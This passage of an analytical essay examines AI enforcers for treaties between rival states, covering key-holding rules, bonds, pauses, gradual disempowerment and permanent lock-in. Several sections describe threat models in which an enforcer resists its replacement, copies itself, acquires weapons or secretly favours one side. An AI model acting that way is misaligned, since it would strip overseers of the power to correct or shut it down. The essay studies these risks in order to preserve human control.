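The Sui wallet's arrangement would not suit two rival states. If State A, State B and a neutral body each held two of six keys, A and the neutral body could together rewrite the agreement against B's wishes. B would have to trust the neutral body almost as much as if that body held every key.

Nine keys divided equally have the same weakness under a simple five-of-nine rule. State A's three holders will presumably follow their government's orders, so A needs only two signatures from the other six. On the earlier assumptions, the chance that at least two of those six are corrupt is 3.3 per cent, about 1,000 times the risk of capture with nine independent holders. The neutral holders might also side with A without being corrupt.

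Requiring signatures from each group works better. Suppose a change needs two of A's three keys, two of B's three and at least one of the three neutral keys. That is still five signatures, but A would now have to corrupt two of B's holders and a neutral one, which has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. However, two absent holders from the same state can block a change that both governments want. The chance that too few holders are available at any given moment is 5.6 per cent. Waiting another day is tolerable for a change that will take weeks to come into force anyway.

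The neutral holders would need protection from both governments. Binance's request to Arbitrum illustrates the pressures they could face. Binance offered to cover the council members' legal liabilities, and the transfer depends on whether any court forbids it. A court in Abu Dhabi has already ordered a freeze on assets linked to the theft. State A's courts could similarly order a neutral holder who lived there to sign, or not to sign. The holders should therefore live in different countries outside both alliances, use different equipment, and have immunity similar to a diplomat's.

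### Should a pause also suspend the obligations?

In an agreement backed by bonds, a pause should stop the penalties but leave the obligations in force. If either state could pause the air-defence agreement for free, and the pause also suspended the rule, a state could leave simply by pausing. Neither state would ever pay an exit fee, and each would be back to the 1 point it gets without an agreement.

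If the pause stops only the payments, the deposits stay locked, the monitors keep recording, and the enforcer collects any penalties once the pause ends. A state that breaks the rule during the pause still expects to lose its bond, only later. The pause also protects a state that distrusts the enforcer, because no money leaves while people investigate. Grant Bauserman had no such protection in Michigan, where the agency took his tax refund while his protest was still pending.

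Sometimes the obligation itself causes the harm, for example if the system that checks officers' signatures fails during a missile attack. A state could then use the paid exit, and the two governments could agree to refund the fee if that state was not at fault.

Designing a pause is harder when the enforcer blocks a forbidden act instead of charging for it. Suppose a chip blocks a missile launch unless an officer enters a key. The designers have to decide in advance whether pausing the chip keeps the missile locked or allows a launch without the key. If the missile stays locked, a fault could leave a country undefended, but if it unlocks, pausing the chip becomes the easiest way to break the rule. Chips are therefore better suited to limiting activities that can wait, such as training a new AI model, than to controlling air defence.

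### Settings for the air-defence agreement

The two states could combine these tools as follows. Each state and a neutral group hold three keys.

| Power | Who can use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the rules** | Two holders from each state and one neutral holder | The change takes effect after 30 days, and either state can cancel it before then |
| **Pause penalties** | Any two of the nine holders | The rule stays in force, the pause ends after 45 days, and each key can support one pause a year |
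| **Pay out a forfeited bond** | The enforcer | The money waits 14 days, so that the accused state can appeal or call a pause |
| **Suspend the rule for one round** | Either state alone | The state pays an exit fee of 8 points |
| **Renew the AI adjudicator's licence** | Two holders from each state | The licence lasts a year, and a human panel takes over if it lapses |
| **Renew automatic enforcement** | Both governments | Enforcement ends after five years, and the rule continues as an ordinary treaty |

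Letting any two of the nine holders rewrite the rules would be reckless, because corrupt holders could reach that threshold 7 per cent of the time. The same threshold is reasonable for a pause, because a mistaken pause only delays payments and enough holders are nearly always available to call one. The pause lasts 45 days, which allows about two weeks to write a repair and 30 days for it to take effect. If it lasted only a week, the faulty enforcer would start taking money again long before the repair took effect.

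The amounts have to fit together too. Suppose each bond is 10 points and the enforcer detects 90 per cent of breaches, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Of the exit fee, 3 points compensate the rival and 5 go to a neutral fund. If the rival received all 8, it would profit whenever a third country attacked the other state. A state whose rival keeps the rule can expect these results:

| Situation | Keep the rule | Suspend it and pay | Break it secretly |
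|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet round | 2 | −3 | −4 |
| Crisis between the two states, when a faster air defence is worth 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile attack by a third country | −10 | −3 | −4 |

A state does best by keeping the rule in a quiet round or in a crisis between the two states, and by paying to suspend it under a real attack. Secret cheating is never the best choice. If each state is attacked in one round in ten, never both at once, and the other rounds are quiet, each averages 1.5 points a round, compared with 1 without an agreement. False alarms lower each state's average by 0.9 points, so an appeal that corrected half of them, without excusing real breaches, would raise the average to about 1.95.

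Some of the margins are thin. If a crisis made a faster air defence worth 11 points, the bond and fee would be too small, and the states would need 30 days to raise them. The states could instead start with a larger bond and fee, but they would then lose more to each false alarm.

After a breach, the two states might also agree to cancel the penalty and divide the bond, since both would gain. Changing the agreement would take 30 days and the bond would be paid out after 14, but the states could call a pause to hold it. The pardon would then need only one neutral signature, so all three neutral holders would have to refuse in order to block it. If they did, the states would have lost some control over their own agreement, but if any holder signed, neither state could count on the full penalty being enforced.

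## Does handing enforcement to AI take control away from people at a new level?

Handing enforcement to AI takes control away from people if the enforcer has a broad task, or if people can't replace it without its cooperation. An enforcer with a narrow task takes away some of their discretion, but they stay in control as long as they can inspect, overrule and replace it. The underlying worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI little by little. That could continue through the enforcer even if officers stayed in charge of air defence.

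### Why governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, for instance by voting, and because governments and economies can't work without them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and listen to them. A government that lives on oil revenue depends on them less and can ignore them more easily.

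Courts and security forces are a further check on governments because the people in them use judgment when they interpret and enforce the law. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. AI systems that worked as intended would not take bribes, build a rival power base or object on grounds of conscience, so Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want them. People could lose influence this way even if no AI sought power.

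A hypothetical example shows how much refusal can matter. Suppose an illegal order takes 20 people to carry out, and any one of them can stop it by refusing or by telling a journalist. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that somebody stops the order is 64 per cent. If obedient AI agents replace 18 of these people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

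AI agents don't have to be that obedient. If copies of one treaty-following agent did all 20 jobs, and that agent refused forbidden orders 90 per cent of the time, the check would be stronger than with people. But a government could remove the check from all 20 jobs at once by retraining one model, whereas with people, the government would have to replace or frighten them one by one.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) holds that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI systems in charge of weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience. In the best-known example, a Soviet air-defence warning system reported in September 1983 that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

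People are not a reliable check, though. Officials and lawyers worked on Robodebt from the start, yet it ran for over four years. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that states have trouble getting their own people to respect treaties, and that junior soldiers have sometimes committed atrocities. Replacing people with AI removes some harmful disobedience as well as some refusals that would have prevented a disaster.

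Other researchers dispute the wider thesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that such scenarios share. AI has progressed fast enough so far that this assumption is probably not the weakest part of the argument for the thesis.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, makes a more damaging objection. It accepts that most people could lose influence once governments no longer need their work, but sees little reason for the leaders of the main powers and AI companies to lose theirs. There are only dozens of these leaders, and if AI systems do what their owners want, truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. The author guesses that a world where AI is aligned and everybody still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe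 caused by misaligned AI.

An AI enforcer could leave two presidents fully in control while their parliaments, courts and citizens lost any say over it, so assessing a treaty includes checking who within each country would control the enforcer.

### One human job for another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to protect people from another can shift the problem instead of solving it. For example, if AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, people keep an income but rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

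The air-defence treaty involves a similar exchange. Officers keep control over launches, but an AI decides whether to punish the other side, a decision that ministers and diplomats used to make. The officers' position then depends on the AI working properly.

But without enforcement, the officers lose their jobs anyway, because both states drop the rule. Kulveit and colleagues recommend laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such limits as stopgaps. The more burdensome the limits are, the harder companies and governments will try to get round them, and countries that ignore them may become the most powerful. An automatic penalty is meant to address this weakness by imposing a heavy loss on those who ignore the rule.

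*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that the best form of arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. Countries would insist on this even without trusting each other's officers, because they would fear fully autonomous weapons more than they fear those officers.

Competition may lead states to give up human control even if they want to keep it. State A might tell its AI to make the country as strong as possible within a year, while State B gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. B's condition limits what its AI can do, so A will probably be stronger at the end of the year, perhaps with no person in charge. B can foresee this and may drop its condition. A binding agreement that imposed the condition on both states would remove that pressure.

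An agreement would slow the loss of human control only in the activities it covers. Two states that must keep human officers in their air defences can still race to automate their intelligence agencies, arms factories and diplomacy. A broader agreement would stop more of this, but its enforcer would have to watch and judge much more of what each state does. So the agreements that would most slow the loss of human control would also give an AI enforcer the most power.

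### What people stop doing

Human enforcement is incomplete, and some of the gaps are useful. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that AI could enable "perfect enforcement", in which even the smallest offence leads to a penalty. People could no longer protest against an unjust law by breaking it, and those who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before they reached court.

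The parties to the air-defence treaty are governments, which need less protection than protesters, but they would still lose the ability to overlook a breach. If an officer in State A fell ill one night and nobody replaced him, State B's ministers might let it pass to avoid embarrassing a government they can work with. An automatic enforcer would record a breach and start the payment.

Delays, appeals and pauses restore part of this discretion. Losing some of it also does little harm, since discretion let the European Commission treat France leniently because it was France.

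Human skill is harder to restore. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions that see human judgment as slow and expensive will keep bypassing it. People then get less practice, until they have the formal authority to contest a decision but not the expertise. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decline can start before AI takes over the work, because people are reluctant to train for a job that AI will soon do. For example, a young lawyer who expected an AI to judge treaty disputes might specialise in something else.

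A plan to have a human panel take over when the AI adjudicator fails may not work, because the panel might not have decided a real case in years. To keep a few people in practice, the states could send the panel a random tenth of all disputes and use the AI for the rest. With 50 disputes a year, the panel would decide five. This would be slower and more expensive than using the AI for every dispute.

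The terms may also become too complicated to follow. According to Kolt, AI could do this to law in general by changing rules faster than people can learn them, giving reasons nobody understands, or demanding precautions only a machine could take. A treaty with separate obligations for every military base, reinterpreted each week in light of new rulings, could also become too complicated to follow, without anybody intending it.

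*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, which might solve many problems of oversight. People already hire lawyers to deal with laws they can't understand, and each government could have its own AI explain the enforcer's rulings. But Kolt points out that most AI agents are likely to run on a handful of underlying models. If the enforcer and both governments' AIs ran on the same model, they might all miss the same mistake.

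To check whether its officials still understand the treaty, each state could ask them to predict the result of a case, without AI help, before the enforcer rules on it. If their predictions got steadily worse, the parties would be losing their understanding of the treaty and could simplify it at the next renewal.

An AI enforcer also needs oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI, and the reviewing AI would then need a reviewer too. Kolt sees the same circularity in using law to control AI when AI helps write the law. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how they should behave, already lists several Claude models as contributors.

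People can break this circle when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a bond went to the right account, or that a judgment cited in a ruling exists. People can also plant test cases whose answers they know. None of these checks would show whether an armed AI would stay neutral in a war, because there is no safe way to test that.

### The company behind the enforcer

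Whoever trained an AI enforcer can usually retrain it. Suppose the two states had chosen a current OpenAI model as their adjudicator. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

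Filling a gap in a treaty is such a situation. A model that gives more weight to what people probably meant, and less to the literal text, might rule differently on software that recommends targets. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the limits and trains its models to respect them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), so neither state would have had a vote.

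This revision may not have changed many answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI also published the change, but a provider could alter an enforcer much less visibly. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions further training, hidden instructions and output filters as ways to do it. A model built by one of the governments would be no easier to trust, and might be harder.

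*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, objects to the same arrangement at Anthropic, which writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The essay compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great, whose tolerant policies had nothing to protect them after his death. As a first step, it proposes an outside board of five to seven people who could delay a model's release by 90 days. The main requirement for a body with real power over the company is that the company cannot dismiss it or change its rules alone.

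The two states could apply this by keeping their own copy of the enforcer and refusing any update they had not both approved. Before each ruling, they could compare the copy's digital fingerprint with the one they recorded when they signed. A match would prove that nobody had changed the model since then, but not that the provider had built it honestly. They would also need to publish the enforcer's standing instructions and check that it received no others.

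The power to retrain an AI enforcer is dangerous if one company or state holds it alone, but it is also the most direct control people have over the AI. The treaty has to specify who must agree before anyone uses that power, as it does for an upgrade key.

### Can people decide less and control more?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI need not mean losing control. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them much closer to what they want. Refusing to hand over big decisions could then be a grave mistake, which the paper compares to leaving them to a ten-year-old.

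The air-defence example partly supports this. With no enforcer, each government can do what it likes with its air defences, but each ends up with 1 point a round and a machine in charge. With a reliable enforcer, each government decides less, because it can't drop the rule without a penalty. But it gets more of what it wants, since it earns 3 points a round and keeps its officers in charge.

A guardian's power over a child ends at a fixed age, and a court can remove a bad guardian before then. These safeguards are missing when people hand decisions to an AI. The results may be good for years, but people still need a way out in case the AI turns out to have different goals or they change their minds. They also need to know that the AI is aligned before they hand over decisions, but METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment even in Anthropic's current models.

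Honest AI advisers might stop leaders from signing a treaty that would take away their power, which is a good reason to consult several models before signing. But this protection has limits. An adviser loyal to a president might truthfully report that the treaty is safe for the president and bad for everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a future in which most people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down such risks, and companies supply them.

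According to the same notes, a gradual problem leaves time to respond because people will understand it better once it begins. This reasoning applies to an enforcer with a one-year licence and a small bond, but much less to an armed enforcer, because people might discover the problem only when they tried to disarm it.

Societies already give important decisions to institutions that politicians can't easily overrule. Many governments leave disputes to judges. They also leave interest rates to a central bank, partly because of the problem Kydland and Prescott described, that a government that promises low inflation is later tempted to break the promise. Few people would describe either arrangement as a loss of human control.

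But people have ways to change these institutions. In the United States, the president nominates the Federal Reserve's governors, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can change the bank's goals by law. A governor whose term has ended cannot stop a successor from taking office. The European Central Bank is harder to redirect, because its main goal is written into a treaty that EU governments can normally change only if they all agree. Judges and central bankers also retire, and while they serve they live under the same laws and prices as everyone else. An AI enforcer has none of these limits unless someone builds in a substitute.

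### Testing whether people are still in control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human control over AI as people's ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern the AI. By this definition, people can delegate a great deal and remain in control. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

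Whether an AI enforcer takes control away from people depends first on how narrow its task is, since a narrow task limits the damage it can do. It also depends on whether people can appoint, inspect, overrule and replace the enforcer without its cooperation. Cutting off its electricity or letting its payment credentials expire could meet this condition, but a stop button that works only because the AI chooses to obey it would not. In an agreement between rival states, the two states should mostly hold these powers jointly, because a state that could replace the enforcer on its own could also escape the agreement.

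| | Deposited bond | Treaty-following agents | Armed joint enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Keep a fixed sum and pay it out after a breach | Almost any government work, within the treaty's limits | Defeat or disarm any state that breaks the settlement |
| **Appoint** | Both states choose the adjudicator | Each state chooses its own agents | Both states, at least the first time |
| **Inspect** | Anyone can check payments, but judgments are harder to check | The owner can, and its rival needs special access | No known test would show what it will do in a war |
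| **Overrule** | Both states can cancel a payment before it goes out | The owner can give the task to a person | Only if the enforcer obeys |
| **Replace** | The states let its licence lapse and recover their deposits | The owner can retrain it or switch it off | Only if people can still disarm it |

The deposited bond leaves people the most control. If the adjudicator goes wrong, a state loses money but keeps its officers and weapons. The main danger is that the adjudicator's task grows. If it keeps filling gaps in the agreement, it could end up deciding how a country may defend itself, even though it only moves money. Limiting penalties to clear breaches of written terms would slow this. Parliaments could also vote on each renewal, so that control does not rest only with the two leaders who signed.

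The owner of treaty-following agents can easily retrain or replace them, which keeps people in control but gives the rival less reason to rely on them. Replacing them could become impractical, though, as they take over more of a government's work. Even if the agents never resisted, nobody else would know how to run its departments.

AI agents that followed a treaty would restore only part of the human power to refuse orders. An agent that refused to break an air-defence treaty might still obey an order to fire on demonstrators, because the treaty doesn't cover that. To restore the rest, its government would need agents that also followed domestic law, and people in enough important posts to object when the law itself was wrong.

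The armed joint enforcer does worst, partly because of its purpose. Neyman's night watchman, for example, would prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence. Unless its instructions made an exception, it would have to stop people from building its replacement.

The states could try to keep the AI enforcer weak enough to overpower. Suppose two states each kept forces worth 10 and gave the enforcer forces worth 15. It could defeat either state alone, but the two together would have 20 and could disarm it if it turned on both. If it secretly favoured State A, however, State A would have no reason to help disarm it, and State B would have only 10 against the 25 held by the enforcer and State A together.

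## Could automatically enforced terms become impossible to revise?

Automatically enforced terms could become impossible to revise if an AI enforcer never changed its goals and nobody had the power to stop it. Some researchers think such an arrangement will become technically feasible and could last for millions of years. A treaty between two rivals is unlikely to go that far, but its parties could keep the legal right to change the terms and still lose any practical way to do so.

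### Why old commitments wore away

Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to last forever, but they needed people to maintain them, and people die, change their minds, rebel or lose wars. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives several examples. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war. The printing press helped spread Protestantism. According to Bryan Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

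Caplan also thinks that changes of leader were the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Death may matter less elsewhere, as an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons.

Written constitutions give a better idea of how long formal commitments last. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, studied the constitutions of nearly every independent state since 1789 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. Half ended within 18 years, and only 19 per cent lasted 50. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a country would replace its constitution, and defeat in war raised that risk by about half.

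Constitutions that were easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for those that were hard to amend. Leaders who cannot amend a constitution may discard it instead. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. However, the comparison counts a constitution as surviving even if amendments have changed it beyond recognition, and countries with flexible constitutions may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

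Rigid terms seem to have seldom become permanent, because people could throw them out. An automatic enforcer might remove that option, so a rigid treaty could last in conditions where a rigid constitution would have collapsed.

### Can one generation bind the next?

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and the dead have no rights over it. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He therefore held that every constitution and law should expire within about 19 years, because by then most of the people who could have agreed to it would be dead. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which coincidentally matches his figure.

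Jefferson expected the reply that later generations could repeal laws they disliked. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles. Letting a law expire is easier than repealing one.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy these take on the accompanying obligations. A debt incurred to repel an invader, for example, also benefits people not yet born. Madison feared that regular expiry would create factions, leave the country without a government for a time and make property insecure. The obstacles that protect a bad law from repeal would also make it hard to renew a good one. He therefore preferred to infer consent wherever people did not openly object.

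That inference is reasonable only if people can object. If the enforcer punished every attempt at change, their silence would not support the inference. The air-defence agreement could partly satisfy both men by letting automatic enforcement expire while the rule continued as an ordinary treaty.

### How AI could keep a goal unchanged

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the old causes of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue in three steps that AGI could store a goal, carry it out faithfully and defend the institution that does so.

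Storing a goal is the easiest part. A computer can keep many copies of a file and correct damage by restoring whatever most copies contain. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from local disasters. A written text would still leave doubt about situations its authors never imagined, so the institution could also store an AI that had discussed many hard cases with them. People could restart that AI centuries later and ask it for a ruling.

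Carrying out the goal is harder, because an AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change its goals. An institution could limit this drift by restarting the original version for every important decision. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and investigate any disagreement. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from any argument that destabilized them, or halt philosophical and technological progress.

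The final step assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so a strike or mutiny could not stop it. The institution would also watch people closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

Using AI to watch everyone could be expensive. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's total output. Finnveden and colleagues expect prices to fall a long way and think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

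They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain about faithful execution, because they cannot exclude every source of drift. They are most confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. They also think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, unless aliens interfere, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent for this as fairly well supported.

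Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it, and they allow that almost nobody might want one that was impossible to change later. But locking in values might not take great effort. Values might stabilise by default if people stopped ageing, no major inventions remained, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal.

Faithful execution looks like the weakest step today. A permanent institution would have to be sure of every later model, and METR's reviewers could not be sure even of Anthropic's current ones. But failing to align AI would not necessarily leave people able to change course. Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would be more likely to end up in charge than to leave people in charge.

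The same technology makes an AI enforcer attractive to rivals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. This could solve commitment problems, but if no party can corrupt the enforcer, later governments may also be unable to correct it.

Such an arrangement might not need a world government. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how two countries could bind themselves indefinitely. They would have to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides was loyal to their treaty. A third country could still conquer them unless defence became much easier than attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get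 set in stone* suggests that defence might gain this advantage if people settled other star systems.

### How a smaller agreement could get stuck

An agreement can become hard to change even if no one dominates the world. Suppose new missiles mean the air-defence rule now puts State A at a disadvantage, while State B still benefits from it. State A needs B's signature to change the rule, and B can refuse or demand major concessions. Revision gets harder with more parties. If each has a 5 per cent chance of preferring the old terms to any change on offer, independently of the others, two parties will both accept a proposal 90 per cent of the time, but 20 parties will all accept one only 36 per cent of the time.

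Other institutions also adapt to a rule. Elkins and colleagues think the American constitution works partly because political life has adapted to its peculiarities. If two air forces designed their radars, bases and training around officers who need a minute to decide, changing the rule would mean replacing much of that too. The automatic cuts to American mandatory spending became entrenched similarly once Congress relied on the savings.

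People can also lose the ability to manage without the enforcer. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a threshold of human expertise below which nobody would sensibly invest in restoring it, because the money would do more good spent on AI. Two governments that had not employed a treaty inspector for 30 years might dislike the enforcer's rulings but still prefer them to having no monitoring.

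An enforcer that treats an amendment as a breach would be more dangerous. Suppose its designers told it to keep human officers in charge, rather than to enforce whatever terms the two states had validly adopted. A proposal to repeal that rule or replace the enforcer would then conflict with its goal. Forethought's example of an AI-enforced constitution has this feature by design. Its military and police systems would look for and prevent attempts to build similar systems that were not loyal to the constitution.

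Passing a guarantee from one AI system to the next could also make it impossible to revise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI would never help it trample on other countries. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. This would probably mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change the AI's goals, an ability many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. The same method could also preserve badly chosen or malicious principles.

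Telling the enforcer to follow the latest valid terms is safer, but somebody then has to decide what counts as valid. If an AI can reject an amendment because it believes one government signed under pressure, it can veto changes to its own instructions. The states could avoid this by treating any amendment as valid once it has the required signatures and a waiting period has passed, and leaving people to judge claims about pressure.

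### Do small agreements grow into permanent ones?

*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow, perhaps very quickly, into more comprehensive ones that settle most things permanently. It argues that if an agreement acceptable to everyone exists, everyone would rather give up military power forever than leave the balance open to challenge.

The prediction that agreements will grow is plausible, because states could reuse the inspectors, keys and tested AI systems they had already paid for. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that a dominant power might at first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then gradually extend this to centuries, deciding along the way what to make permanent. Lock-in might therefore happen without anyone choosing it at a single moment.

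Some past agreements have grown, but they have been less permanent than the essay predicts. The European Union grew out of a 1951 treaty on coal and steel, yet Britain left in 2020. Washington and Moscow signed a series of arms control treaties, but the series broke off when New START ended. These cases show that governments have repeatedly valued a way out, but they do not refute the prediction, because an automatic enforcer might have prevented both exits.

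A state can also accept terms today without wanting them forever. Suppose that after five years the air-defence rule has an 80 per cent chance of still being worth 3 points a round to each state and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing because technology has changed, while having no agreement is worth 1 point. A permanent rule would then average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 points. If either state could decline to renew it, the average would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6.

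Renewals can fail even when both states want to keep the rule. If this happens with probability *r*, the renewable version is worth 2.6 − 1.6*r*, so the permanent one is better only when *r* is above 12.5 per cent. If an outdated rule cost each state 9 points a round, the permanent version would average 0.6, which is worse than no agreement.

The result changes if a lapse means war, valued at, say, −20 points. Both states would then keep even a worthless rule, and any risk of an accidental lapse would give them a reason to make it permanent. The essay's prediction is therefore more convincing for a settlement that disarms both sides than for a rule about who approves a launch.

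Rivals may also feel pressure to make lasting commitments early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that the United States and China could both gain from promising to share future power while neither knows which will come out ahead. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has much less reason to agree. The article describes the case for some early deals as fairly compelling but warns that people could make commitments with enormous consequences before they are wise enough to judge them. It recommends capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, requiring the parties to show that they understand the terms, and allowing them to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. If a deal were enforced automatically, someone would need the authority to decide that it had been misconceived and the means to stop the enforcer.

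### What could keep the future open

Permanence can be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent worse values from becoming permanent. If a world has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. A lasting ban on such dictatorships would remove some choices but could protect many more.

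An agreement can also fix a procedure for change instead of an outcome. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent a revolution but still let the population vote to change the system.

But a voting procedure protects the future only if the voters remain independent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from humans. If those AI systems could vote, elections could continue without any prospect of change. Forethought adds that people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences, so a regime could create citizens who would never want to vote it out.

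Some rivals may value an open future. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that they could settle the control of weapons and leave culture and other matters undecided. But how much they leave open would depend on the negotiators, and a leader who wanted a particular religion or party to survive forever would have a reason to sign terms that could never be revised.

Conflict between permanent institutions could also disrupt their founders' plans. A reader of Forethought's summary suggested that institutions with incompatible values might fight until something like natural selection determined which survived. That would make the future less predictable without giving people more control over it.

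The most practical safeguard against permanent terms is the ability to switch the AI enforcer off. If two states hold the only copies of the enforcer and control its payment credentials, they can end an agreement backed by bonds even if the enforcer's goals never change. They lose this protection if the enforcer can copy itself elsewhere, acquire its own resources or defend itself with weapons. Each of these abilities would make it more reliable in a crisis, so to keep the power to stop it, the states would have to accept some risk that enforcement will be interrupted.

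### When the right to revise exists only on paper

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Forethought notes that this includes societies whose leaders could change course but never will. A treaty with a good amendment clause could therefore still be locked in if its parties would never use the clause.

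Automatically enforced terms could become impossible to revise without anyone intending it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that each decision to delegate something to AI may be reasonable even though the decisions together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions. The states should therefore check whether people still use their powers, as well as what the agreement's text allows. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that human control may not be meaningful if a person's role is reduced to quickly endorsing what a machine proposes.

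| What the treaty still allows | What prevents it in practice | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Both states can amend the terms | One state gains too much from them to agree | The price of its consent rises with each proposal |
| Either state can decline to renew | Its equipment and budgets depend on the treaty | Renewals pass without a review, and nobody has a plan for expiry |
| A human panel can replace the AI adjudicator | The panel has lost the necessary skills | Members approve rulings within seconds and fail practice cases |
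| The states can replace the enforcer | The enforcer treats a replacement as a breach | It reports work on a replacement as suspicious |
| The states can shut the enforcer down together | It has copies or weapons they do not control | They can no longer list every place where it runs |

The states could test these powers before they need them. Once a year they could pass a harmless amendment, such as a new format for reports, and switch the enforcer off for a week while people handled its cases. The rule would stay in force, as in an emergency pause. They could also run a replacement enforcer on old cases to check that the existing one did not interfere.

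If the states failed a test, they might still be able to train new staff, buy different equipment or renegotiate, so the failure would not prove that the terms had become impossible to revise. They could use the result to identify what to repair while they still could. If they started cancelling the tests because neither could manage a week without the enforcer, they should reduce its role before adding anything else to the agreement.
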